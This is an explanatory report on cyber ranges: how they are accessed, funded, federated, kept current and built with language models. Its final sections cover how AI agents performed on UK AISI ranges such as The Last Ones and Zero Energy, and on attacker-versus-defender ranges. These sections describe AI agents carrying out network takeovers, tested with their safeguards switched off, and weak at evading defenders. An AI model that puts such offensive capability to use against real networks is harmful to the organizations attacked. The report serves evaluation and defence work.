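Here T is the average length of an event, m is the number of test beds, u is the share of their time in use, and C is the chance that all of them are busy when a request arrives. The table assumes that events last three weeks. Its values for u are the range's reported use for 2014 (82%) and for the last six months of that period (98%).

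| Test beds | Share of time in use | Chance that all are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 63% | 2.6 weeks |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 36 weeks |
| 32 | 98% | 87% | 4 weeks |

Real waits were probably much shorter than 36 weeks, because customers book ahead and can move their dates, and a queue takes years to grow long enough to produce that average. But the calculation shows why a range that is almost never idle serves its users badly, even though its managers can present high use as a success.

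The last row shows the number of test beds the Center hoped to have by 2019. Ferguson planned to grow from five test beds and 55 events a year to 32 test beds and 300 to 400 events. (He counted five test beds in 2016, while other accounts of the range give four.) That is about 11 events per test bed a year before and after, so the Center was relying on more equipment, not faster events. The queue would still shorten, because one of 32 test beds is likely to come free soon. This advantage is smaller if an event can run only at the site with the right aircraft parts or security approval.

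More test beds do not remove every shortage. Each free event also uses up part of the contract under which Lockheed Martin supports the range. The Army once had to extend that contract because training had brought it close to its ceiling, according to Defense Daily's *Amid Heavy Operational Tempo, Lockheed Martin Awarded Extension For National Cyber Range*. Attackers are scarce too, and an office will not learn much from a free test bed without them. In its latest list of needs, DOT&E asks for more trained red teams to meet the growing demand for tests against a live adversary.

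### The Air Force's mix of central funds and fees

The US Department of the Air Force's cyber range manual, *DAFMAN13-212V3* (2022), sets out a compromise between free use and full charging. The Air Force assigns units to particular ranges for particular kinds of training, and central funds pay for the basic service. If a user regularly needs more than the budget covers, the two sides sign a reimbursement agreement.

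A unit whose own command has no suitable range can ask other commands for help, and then the rest of the Defense Department. If nobody can help, the range squadron sends a central authority a formal statement of the need. This procedure gives the people who plan new ranges a record of what existing ones could not do. Charging for access would not by itself create this record, because a customer who can't afford the range stays away.

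Air Force ranges are harder for other services to use than for the Air Force itself, and hardest for allies. A range may discuss another service's needs, but it must consult its parent command before committing extra resources to that service's training. Allies have to apply in writing through the range's commander and the offices that handle relations with their country. Air Force headquarters and the range then work out what support is available. Military lawyers and the US diplomatic mission in the ally's country review the resulting agreement. An allied team would therefore have to apply long before even a short exercise.

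### DETERLab and SPHERE

Universities have run testbeds on much more open terms. The best known was DETERLab, which the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) ran with the University of California, Berkeley, and the company SPARTA. They built it on Emulab, the University of Utah's software for setting up experimental networks. In 2009, ISI described it as a public facility with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The Department of Homeland Security later sponsored it, according to the *Report of the Third Global Experimentation for Future Internet (GEFI 2018) Workshop* (2019).

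DETERLab served 389 research teams from 278 institutions, with 1,042 researchers in 46 countries, according to its successor, SPHERE. Teachers used it for 230 classes with more than 20,000 students. The National Cyber Range ran about 140 events up to late 2016. The figures aren't directly comparable, because DETERLab had more years to attract users and a student's homework needs far fewer resources than a military exercise. Even so, a facility that requires security clearances could hardly have admitted 20,000 students.

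The NSF awarded $18 million to build SPHERE, according to USC Viterbi's *New 4-Year Construction Project To Create an Open Cybersecurity Testbed* (2023). ISI, Northeastern University and the University of Utah are building it over four years. A poster by SPHERE (2025) reported that, by the end of the first year, the team had moved DETERLab's users to SPHERE and opened some general-purpose machines to trial users. The award pays only for construction, so the universities will need another source of money to run the testbed.

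Researchers and teachers can use SPHERE free of charge for non-profit work, according to an article published by USENIX, an association for computing researchers. They request an account and reserve machines, which nobody else can use during the reservation. This is much quicker than applying to a board that meets monthly, but machines can still run short. Demand probably peaks before conference deadlines, and machines stay unavailable when someone forgets to cancel a reservation.

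Users of an open testbed can publish, and SPHERE's staff want them to. The staff ask on SPHERE's *Outreach* page for a citation in any paper that relies on the testbed. They also help conferences with artefact evaluation, in which reviewers run the software behind a paper to check whether it works as reported. They did this at the security conference NDSS in 2025 and planned to do so at two other conferences. A reviewer who uses the same testbed as the authors doesn't have to guess how they configured their machines.

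Researchers can also leave whole experiments for others to use. The collection includes software from published papers, reconstructed datasets and a simulation of a car's internal network, according to a SPHERE poster (2026). The organizers hope to preserve them after their projects end. A doctoral student can then start from a working network instead of spending months building one.

Open access is risky because it lets people whom the operators barely know use a testbed for attacks. SPHERE is also less isolated than a military range. *CISAF* (2025), which analyzes risks to research facilities, describes how machines in an experiment can reach the internet freely through a dedicated channel and how users can allow connections from outside. Some research needs these connections, such as measuring how real websites behave, but a careless or malicious user could attack someone else's computers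 from the testbed.

SPHERE sets different security rules for different experiments. Some run in complete isolation, others may download software or take internet measurements, and some may do risky work with malware. The operators also need to protect the testbed itself, which holds its users' personal data and passwords. According to SPHERE, they spent a week in February 2026 working on its security with specialists from Trusted CI, the NSF's cybersecurity centre. An open testbed avoids the expense of clearances and secure buildings, but it has to spend more on supervising its users.

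### Sharing ranges through a federation

The US military has linked separately owned ranges over secure networks for years. According to the Department of Defense, by late 2016 the Pentagon's secret test network had 74 working sites, and a second network that keeps several secrecy levels apart had 43. The National Cyber Range holds events with other ranges over the second network and another called the Joint Information Operations Range.

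An organization joins such a network by installing a node, a secure connection point. Norket's *NPS Gains Access to Joint Information Operations Range* reports that the Naval Postgraduate School, a university for military officers, gained a node on that range. Its staff and students can now take part in classified experiments without going to a range. But they all work for, or study with, the same military, and federation is harder between countries and between civilian and military owners.

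The European Union has partly funded ACTING, a platform that tries to cross those boundaries. The platform is a marketplace and coordination system for ranges, not a range itself. *ACTING* (2026) acknowledges that its value depends on how many range owners offer their services there. If few do, customers have little reason to visit, which gives other owners little reason to join.

Suppose a navy wants to practise against an attack that falsifies satellite navigation signals and then infects a ship with ransomware, which is one of ACTING's three example scenarios. One range has a copy of a satellite control centre and another has a copy of a ship's network. The booking would go like this:

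1. The navy picks the exercise from a catalogue or designs its own by dragging machines, networks and traffic generators onto a canvas.
2. A program called the Service Broker checks a database of what each range can do and how much free equipment it has.
3. If the two ranges together can meet the request, the platform produces an invoice, reserves the equipment and asks both owners to activate it. If not, the broker suggests alternatives in order of suitability.
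4. The platform translates the design into instructions that each range's software can carry out.
5. During the exercise, each range records what its trainees do, and a central program combines the records into one set of scores.

The fourth step depends on a common language for describing exercises. Two ranges may use different software to start a virtual machine, and one may define a "phishing attack" as a single email while the other includes the password theft that follows. ACTING's language describes which machines exist, what happens to them and when, and what the trainees should do about it. Software checks each description for missing or badly formed parts before anyone runs the exercise.

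Common scoring is harder than it looks. ACTING can measure how long a trainee took, how many correct actions they performed, whether they completed a task, and how closely their commands followed a prepared solution. It also marks written answers by formula:

essay score = 0.8 × similarity + 0.1 × spelling + 0.1 × clarity

"Similarity" means closeness to a reference answer. Every range uses the same formula, so scores from different sites are easier to compare. But a trainee who finds a good solution the organizers didn't think of could lose most of the marks at every site.

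ACTING's developers list legal constraints, trust, governance and long-term funding among the obstacles to federation, alongside technical ones such as identity checks and secure data exchange. In the navy's exercise, for instance, the ranges' owners would have to agree on who may see the trainees' scores, who is liable if malware crosses from one range to the other, and whose secrecy rules apply to the recordings. The owners would have to negotiate these terms themselves before software could enforce them. The developers have demonstrated scenarios but leave systematic measurement of how well the platform works to future research.

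*Federated Cybersecurity Testbed as a Service (FCTaaS)* (Satam, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for linking testbeds. The NSF, a South Korean government institute and the University of Arizona supported the work. International funding is easier to arrange when the testbeds hold no military secrets.

For some exercises, NATO uses a range in Tallinn that Estonia provides, and allied teams connect to it from their own countries. This is simpler than a federation because the allies need only one technical platform and one main set of rules. But they depend on Estonia's equipment and staff, and can use only what Estonia has built. A federation makes more sense when an exercise needs rare equipment that no single country owns.

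### Companies as suppliers and operators

Private companies take part in most of these arrangements. A 2022 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that China's government has built its ranges with industry and universities. These ranges serve purposes from teaching to national security. In the United States, Lockheed Martin built the National Cyber Range and then helped run it.

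Lockheed's double role carries a risk that staff who prepare tests could learn where a competitor's product is weak. The range's customers in 2016 included the programmes for the P-8A patrol aircraft, which Boeing makes, and the Triton drone, which Northrop Grumman makes. Even if nobody at Lockheed has ever misused knowledge from such tests, the government has to control the risk through contract terms and limits on who sees the results.

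Companies and non-profits sell cheap access to ranges by subscription. U.S. Cyber Range, which serves schools, hosts hacking competitions from $80 a month and charges $326 a month for up to 1,500 players, or about 22 cents per player if every place is taken. These prices are possible because all the players solve puzzles from the same library, and can't be compared with the cost of copying a warship's network for one customer.

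Governments also hire companies to build ranges for serious tests. SpecterOps, a security company, sells large ranges for testing AI models' hacking skills. *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* describes the company's offer of dozens of ready-made scenarios, as well as custom ones, all run on equipment that SpecterOps operates. Its designers base the scenarios on attacks they have carried out for clients. A public body would struggle to hire such people at government salaries, and it can start testing much sooner if it buys from a company.

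The page includes a statement from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, thanking SpecterOps for designing and building the ranges used in some of the institute's research. SpecterOps describes itself as neutral, with "no bias toward any model architecture or vendor ecosystem", but it earns income from both the institute and the companies that develop the models the institute tests.

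This could distort a test in several ways. A developer that had bought the same scenario, or a similar one, could practise on it before the government's test. A supplier might avoid designing a range that embarrasses a large customer. It also has an incentive to tell buyers that its ranges are harder and more realistic than others, and buyers can't easily check this without building their own. There is no evidence that SpecterOps has done any of this. A government can reduce the first risk by buying scenarios that the supplier may not sell to anyone else, but it then pays the whole cost of designing them.

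### Openness against secrecy

The best argument for open access comes from DARPA's intrusion-detection tests. Mahoney and Chan, who were university researchers, could expose the flaws in the simulated traffic only because MIT Lincoln Laboratory had shared its recordings. If the laboratory had kept them private, others would have gone on citing the scores with no way to discover the problem.

Secrecy can also protect an organization from criticism. Van Riper's report criticizing Millennium Challenge stayed secret for 22 years. Parts of it may have needed to stay secret, but the public could not read his main objections while the concepts he criticized were still in use.

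There are good reasons for closed access too. The National Cyber Range's managers point out that work on an operational network can expose weaknesses, tactics and tools that military teams depend on. Publishing a faithful copy of a warship's network would do the same, since an enemy could practise on it. Even harmless test questions are worth keeping secret, because people who have seen them score better. Publication is also irreversible, whereas an organization can release a secret scenario later, once it has replaced the scenario or repaired the weakness.

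Often, though, only part of a test needs protection. An operator can publish the software that builds networks, the program that imitates users and the scoring method, while withholding the copied network and the attack. The Pentagon already has a collection of reusable test tools and lessons learned, but shares it only with its own test community, so outsiders can't correct mistakes in the tools.

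Opening a range to outside users also does not make its results public. *ATEC Opens Army Test Ranges to Industry Through New Scheduling Portal* (Smith, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US Army began letting private companies book time on four of its American test ranges and one in Morocco without first needing a federal contract. These are physical ranges, not cyber ranges, but they show that a military owner can admit outside companies when it controls what they see. A company that tests its own drone there has no duty to tell anyone how it performed.

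Information about access is the easiest to release. In its 2017 budget form, the Pentagon listed three measures of the National Cyber Range's performance: the increase in computing power, the number of events it could support, and the number of similar facilities. None of them measured how long test offices waited or how many requests the board postponed. Publishing wait times and postponements would help Congress decide whether to pay for more capacity, and an enemy would learn almost nothing from them about the systems under test.

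## What does it take to keep a range up to date?

A cyber range needs new computers every few years, new software more often, and new attacks whenever real attackers change their methods. It also needs renewed security approvals and staff who understand how it works. Engineers can automate much of the rebuilding, and since 2025 researchers have shown that language models can write working range configurations. But people still have to judge whether the result resembles the network and adversary it is meant to represent.

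The National Cyber Range's managers wrote in a briefing for NDIA, a defence industry association, that the assets of cyber ranges change rapidly, while those of traditional ranges change slowly. Some parts of a cyber range also go out of date faster than others.

| What ages | Signs of age | What operators must do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Computers fail, or their makers stop supplying parts and fixes | Replace equipment in stages and plan the next round early |
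| Operating systems and applications | Virtual employees use programs that real offices have dropped | Rebuild the stored machines and check that they still work together |
| Known vulnerabilities | An update closes the hole that a scenario needs, or every defender already knows it | Preserve old versions of vulnerable programs and add newly discovered flaws |
| Adversary methods | The red team attacks as intruders did five years ago | Revise the attacks after recent real incidents |
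| Security approvals | An approval expires or no longer covers the equipment | Schedule reassessments and leave time for test runs |
| Staff knowledge | Only one engineer knows why a server has an odd setting | Write the reasons down, train successors and recruit |

Some of these tasks conflict. Suppose the file server in the 50-machine imitation company has a known hole that the attacker is supposed to use. Updating the server would close the hole and ruin the scenario, but keeping the whole machine on old software could leave other holes open, and the attacker might use one of those instead.

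Adversary methods are especially hard to keep current. In 2020, *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* predicted that AI-driven attacks would make existing range tools less effective, and called for ranges that reconfigure themselves in real time. Operators can adjust some attack software. On Crate, a Swedish defence range, they can change a profile to make the automated attacker scan the network more or less often (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*). But this only changes how the attacker uses its existing techniques, so someone still has to add new ones.

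### The National Cyber Range's 2016 refit

The National Cyber Range paused its events between July and September 2016 to replace computers, add capacity and prepare for a periodic security reassessment, according to the Department of Defense. The refit doubled the number of events the range could run at once. Formal test runs for the reassessment were due in early 2017.

Doing all this in one pause avoided a second closure. Refitting before the approval also made sense, because an approval granted just before the refit would have covered computers that were about to be removed. But customers lost time on a range that was already running above its original capacity.

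The managers started planning the next refresh almost immediately. Their plans for fiscal 2017, which began in October 2016, included engineering work to replace equipment approaching "end of life" or "end of service", which usually means that the maker will stop selling or supporting it. In May 2017 the Department requested money for 2018, partly to refurbish range hardware nearing the end of its life. This was probably older equipment that the 2016 refit had left in place, since new computers were unlikely to wear out within a year. A range this size therefore needs continuous renewal, although it closes for this work only occasionally.

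The Test Resource Management Center now has several sites, so it could in principle refit one while the others stay open. This would work only if another site has the equipment and approval a customer needs. Connections between sites need approval too. In 2016 the control system for the Pentagon's secret test network went through its own reaccreditation.

When staff leave a range, they take knowledge that new equipment can't replace. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range* page listed staff as one of the range's four key components, along with the secure building, the security architecture and the testing tools. According to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* news page, the Defense Department later expanded an event in Orlando for companies that might supply more people for cybersecurity testing. These recruits may have the right general skills, but they still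 need to learn how and why earlier staff built each network.

### Writing the network down as code

A written description that software can use to build machines preserves some of that knowledge. Crate, which has hosted exercises since 2008, has scripts that read such a description, create the virtual machines, add users from lists of names and install programs.

Crate's operators also take snapshots, which save the machines' complete state, including any changes someone made by hand. They can restore a snapshot after an exercise, but an old snapshot restores old software, so snapshots are better for resetting a range than for updating it.

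Describing a range in code makes it easier to update because engineers can change one line and rebuild. But a rebuilt range can break even if nobody has changed the code. If the code specifies only "the mail server", next year's build may install a newer version that doesn't work with the rest of the network. Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *NICE* by pinning, which means recording exactly which version of each program to install.

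One of their examples is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. The test has three virtual machines and works as follows:

1. The server runs a vulnerable version of OpenSSL on an otherwise recent operating system.
2. A client sends the server a private message that contains a secret number.
3. The third machine attacks the server and saves whatever leaks out.
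4. The test passes only if the secret number is in the saved data.

This resolves the conflict over the file server, because only the component that the scenario needs stays old. If the flaw depends on the surrounding system, engineers can pin the whole system to an earlier date instead. They can also run the attack against a repaired version. If the attack still succeeds, the test is detecting something other than the flaw.

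Without such records, rebuilding old vulnerabilities can take a lot of work. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people spent more than 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 memory flaws and succeeded with only 54.9% of them, largely because the original reports left out details of the software and its settings.

Engineers can also check a description before they build anything. *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (Costa, Russo and Armando, 2020) presents a language in which a designer lists requirements, such as "this server has more than 200 GB of disk" or "this machine has that vulnerability". A program called a solver then searches for a network that meets every requirement and fits the available equipment. If there is none, the designer finds out before construction starts. However, the solver does not carry out the attack, so a scenario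 that passes this check may still be impossible to complete.

### A range can run and still have no solution

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its system builds ranges from a library of 239 vulnerable programs. In each range, an attacker has to break into three machines in turn, each in a different part of the network.

AI agents first attack each program separately and record what the attack needs and what it gains. Software then combines programs into complete ranges in which each attack gains what the next one needs. For example, an attack that only allows reading files on a machine can't lead to one that requires running commands there. Finally, an agent with the recorded instructions attempts the whole attack.

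The researchers examined 200 of these ranges closely. In 190, all the machines and services ran properly. The agent completed the attack in 120 of those, 89 at the first attempt and 31 after a second agent diagnosed what went wrong. An operator who checked only that everything was running would have accepted 70 ranges with no demonstrated solution. Typical obstacles are a firewall that blocks a connection the attack needs and a missing tool on a captured machine.

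Some of the project's rejected ranges may be solvable, since a different model retried 150 of them and solved 12. But an unsolvable range can seriously distort an evaluation's results, because the builder's mistake looks like the participant's lack of skill. Operators should repeat the full attack after every significant update, since a changed firewall rule can block a route that used to work.

### Reuse saves money but makes ranges familiar

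Reuse is the main way to reduce the work of keeping a range up to date. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports that writing an exercise from scratch takes a long time but rerunning it for a new group needs only small adjustments. If the imitation company took 20 weeks of work to build and two weeks to adapt for each later event, ten events would take 38 weeks with reuse and 200 without it. The Pentagon's planned library of red, blue and gray environments relied on the same saving.

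Participants learn the environment when a range keeps reusing it. Costa and colleagues wrote that the Michigan Cyber Range had a single virtual setting, four buildings in a fictional town called Alphaville. NATO's Locked Shields exercise used a new scenario each year and ran it for only two days. Costa and colleagues argued that repeated use makes training much less effective, though they did not measure the effect. A team that remembers where the stolen files were doesn't need to investigate. An AI agent could gain the same advantage if a published solution was in its training data.

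A range can produce varied scenarios from reused parts. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to generate many scenarios from one specification, whereas many earlier systems produced only one per specification. But a large set of scenarios can be less varied than its size suggests. Jiang and colleagues' 1,148 accepted ranges come from five basic network layouts and contain 287 different attack routes. Each route appears in four ranges with different surrounding machines, so someone who had learned it in one could use it in the other three.

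Too much variation makes results hard to compare. An operator can keep one version fixed to measure progress and generate new versions to check whether a high score comes from skill or memory.

### Language models that build ranges

Language models can write the configuration files that describe a network, but their first attempts often fail. The most successful systems give the model documentation, automatic checks and chances to correct its mistakes.

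*ARCeR* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for instructors who don't know a range's file format. The instructor describes the network in ordinary language, and a language model looks up the relevant parts of the range's manual and writes the file. The range's checker returns any errors for the model to fix. The system can then start the network if the instructor agrees.

For a harder trial, experts wrote 20 descriptions. ARCeR produced valid files for 18 of them within three attempts, but for only four on the first attempt. Experts read the 18 files and found that five did not fully match the request. In two of these, ARCeR had failed to set up something important, such as a simulated attack. The checker could not catch this, because a file can be valid without containing an attack. ARCeR also cannot tell in advance when a request exceeds what the range can do.

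In *AgentCyTE*, Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues (2025) concentrated on repairing a model's errors. When they showed a model its error and asked for a correction, it often repeated the same useless edit. Their system instead asks for several possible explanations of the error, tries a different fix for each and keeps the best. It runs for up to six rounds, with five fixes in each. A result counted as correct if the file met the formal rules of CORE, a network emulator, so the scores do not show that the networks worked.

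Three of the same researchers, Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, later gave the model a smaller role in *ScenarioForge* (2026). The model proposes a network, and conventional software builds it from a catalogue of components. In this system, a small open-weight model, which anyone can download, did as well as a leading commercial one. The table compares the three systems with models working alone.

| System and task | What counted as success | Model alone | Full system |
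|---|---|---|---|
| ARCeR: 10 simple requests | A valid file that met the request | 0 of 10; 6 of 10 with the manual | 10 of 10 |
| AgentCyTE: new networks | A file that met the format's rules | 17–28% | 84–94% |
| ScenarioForge: 50 requests | The emulator could construct the network | 4 of 50; 41 of 50 with detailed instructions | 50 of 50 |

Constructing a network is easier than running it. Acosta and colleagues started 50 ScenarioForge networks from each of two models, and 46 from one and 47 from the other passed the first time. Most of the failures involved components that did not work on the test computer's type of processor.

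They also prepared 226 fixed scenarios, all of which started and passed live checks of their services, files and firewalls. A script follows each scenario's intended solution and tests some steps, but leaves the attacks on vulnerable programs to a participant or another tool. The script therefore gives weaker evidence that a scenario can be solved than Jiang and colleagues' complete attacks do.

Models can also help supply vulnerabilities. Nguyen and colleagues gave an inexpensive model 110 known flaws, and it produced working tests for 60 (54.5%). Each attempt cost $0.73 on average, or about $1.34 per success, not counting the cost of human review. People checked 12 of the successes and found that all were genuine, though some were unrealistic. They also saw a few tests pass on one system but fail on another.

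### What still needs an expert

Automatic checks can establish that a file is valid, a network starts or an attack works, but not that the network resembles a real one. ScenarioForge's background traffic, for example, includes artificial data with the markings of photos or video but no pictures. This is enough to keep a network busy, but an intrusion detector might learn to recognize it, as happened with the simulated Air Force base. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) points out that ARCeR's checks cover configuration and deployment but not realism, threat coverage or the effect on trainees.

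Threat coverage is how many of the attacks that matter appear in the scenarios. Jiang and colleagues' ranges use publicly known software flaws, exploited one after another along a single path. Real intruders also trick employees and use stolen passwords, so an organization could generate thousands of these ranges without testing how its staff respond to a malicious email.

Models can help with narrow tasks in this work. The organizers of the tabletop exercises found them useful for rewriting emails in a character's voice, varying the material and spotting gaps in a scenario's milestones, but not as a substitute for design judgement. In the imitation company, software could rebuild the 50 machines overnight and check that the old attack still works, but someone who has investigated recent break-ins would have to decide whether an intruder would still use that attack.

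## What have cyber ranges shown about AI agents?

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI agent had completed a full takeover of one of its imitation companies for the first time, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December, two newer models had broken into a much harder range in every completed run. These results are strong evidence that agents can carry out long attacks on networks that nobody is watching, but weaker evidence about defended networks, because attackers have done much worse in the few experiments with a live defender.

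Earlier tests on cyber ranges used software built for narrow jobs. In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, programs scanned machines, installed patches and competed against one another on an isolated network. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory assembled a range to test security tools based on machine learning, as Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues describe in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026). More recent tests put general-purpose language models on ranges, give them hacking tools and leave them to work out the attack.

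### The Last Ones

AISI has long tested models with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model finds a weakness in a system and retrieves a hidden string of characters. Each task tests a skill in isolation, but a real intruder has to chain dozens of actions across many machines. AISI therefore added cyber ranges, which SpecterOps helped build.

The best known of these ranges is The Last Ones, a simulated company with about 20 machines across four separate parts of a network. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI also marks nine milestones along the way, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes.

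AISI scores an agent by the number of steps it completes, averaged over several attempts. During an attempt, the agent learns only whether it has finished the whole task, not whether it is on the right path.

Because the steps form a chain, an agent that gets stuck at step 12 gets no credit for skills it would have needed at step 20. This happened on AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

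Averages can also hide how much attempts differ. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, and three of those attempts reached all 32. The other seven must have averaged about 18:

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) ÷ 7 = 17.7

The model's typical result was thus either complete success or a stop not much past halfway, and few attempts may have ended near 22.

### How far the score depends on the budget

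A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. Testers limit how many tokens an agent may use in one attempt, and on The Last Ones the limit is 100 million. Tokens the model reads count towards the limit, and an agent rereads much of its earlier work each time it acts, so it uses far more tokens than it writes.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined how such limits affect scores on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones. When an agent's conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary that the model wrote, so the agent could work for much longer than its memory would otherwise allow. The earlier tests on The Last Ones used a very similar method.

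McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets substantially improved performance on hacking tasks and several other kinds of work. Newer models also gained more from large budgets, so a test with a small budget can miss much of the progress between generations. They therefore recommend reporting a curve of performance against tokens instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the end of the test, the test has measured only part of what the model can do.

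This was the case on The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview was still improving in April when it reached the testers' limit of 100 million tokens. AISI expected it to do better with more. A criminal group could easily afford to exceed that limit. An attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so a billion tokens would cost about $850 at the same price per token.

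The evidence is more limited for older models. AISI stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens, and gave some later models only five attempts beyond that point. GPT-4o's progress levelled off early, so a larger budget might not have helped it much, but its results aren't directly comparable with those of models that had ten times as many tokens.

### From the first completion to saturation

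The table shows the main results on The Last Ones in 2026, all with a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Reported | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | 11 | None reported |
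| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. The developer had not released a new model between the two tests, so evaluators who test only at launch could miss a large improvement.

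The July figures come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By then, four closed-weight models, which people can use only through their developers, had completed the range. Little more than three months after the first report of a completion, the assessment concluded that completing the range was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

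The Last Ones still distinguishes leading models from weaker ones, with average scores of 11, 17 and 28.5, but it no longer distinguishes the leading models from one another very well. If attempts are independent, a model that completes the range in six of ten attempts has a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88% for its true success rate, and one that completes it in seven has an interval of 35% to 93%. AISI would need far more than ten attempts to tell which of two such models is better.

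Ten attempts are also too few to confirm some apparent improvements. Three completions in ten attempts are compatible with a true completion rate of 7% to 65%, so the completions alone don't prove that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better than the first on The Last Ones. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the first could not finish, and this makes that conclusion more convincing.

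### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a route to the goal, so an agent has to find weaknesses they overlooked.

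Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reported that experts spent five months building Zero Energy. AISI had expected the range to last "a lot longer" than it did, as Shanklin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, an article on the same result. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

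Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even 74% would be very high for a network with no planted route. The range completely separated two generations of OpenAI's models, but the newer one succeeded every time, so only its speed and cost were left to measure.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI removed the safeguards to measure the model's ability, so their absence doesn't weaken the evidence about that ability. Because of the head start, 5 hours 18 minutes is a poor estimate of how long the intended task takes.

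The NCSC nevertheless advised organizations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That advice does not depend on exactly how long the model took, because organizations can no longer count on attackers lacking the patience or expertise for a long intrusion.

### What an undefended range leaves out

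AISI pointed out in April that its ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools, or penalties for setting off alarms. In the 50-machine imitation company, an agent that triggered 500 alarms on the way to the file server would get the same score as one that triggered none. A competent security team at a real company might cut off the first agent's access after a few alarms.

AI agents may be improving more slowly at hiding from defenders than at other hacking skills. In September 2026, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although the model's abilities could pose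 "meaningful risk to real-world systems".

Irregular's targets and Zero Energy had different defences, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Together, the findings suggest that an undefended range exaggerates how quickly the danger to well-defended organizations is growing, because it measures the skills that have improved most.

But many real networks also have nobody watching them, so The Last Ones may be fairly representative of a small company without a security team in this respect. Some evidence also comes from outside ranges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test in which a system of several AI agents searched for weaknesses on a university network of 8,000 machines and did better than nine of ten human participants. Unlike The Last Ones, that network had not been built to be solvable.

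### Putting a defender in the range

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested cyber ranges in which one language model attacks while a second defends, which they call dynamic cyber ranges. The defender can close weaknesses, watch for intruders and react, whereas the machines in an ordinary range do nothing until the attacker interacts with them.

In the first tests, an attacker ran alone. It captured all five flags in a small commercial training laboratory in 77 minutes, and 52% of the flags in a larger one with 15 machines. On MHBench, an open-source range platform, it captured 67 of 164 flags across eight scenarios. It also achieved full control in professional and military exercises with more than 20 machines.

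Then they tried three ways of placing defenders on MHBench:

- One defender on a single machine that the attacker was likely to pass through.
- A separate defender on every machine, with no coordination between them.
- One defender with full control of every machine, which could apply the same protections across the whole network.

The table compares results with and without a defender in four scenarios. For MHBench it uses the most effective placement.

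| Scenario | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| MHBench, 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence exercise, 16 machines | All machines | No machines |
| Company network, 13 machines | 11 machines | 45% fewer machines, at a third of the speed |

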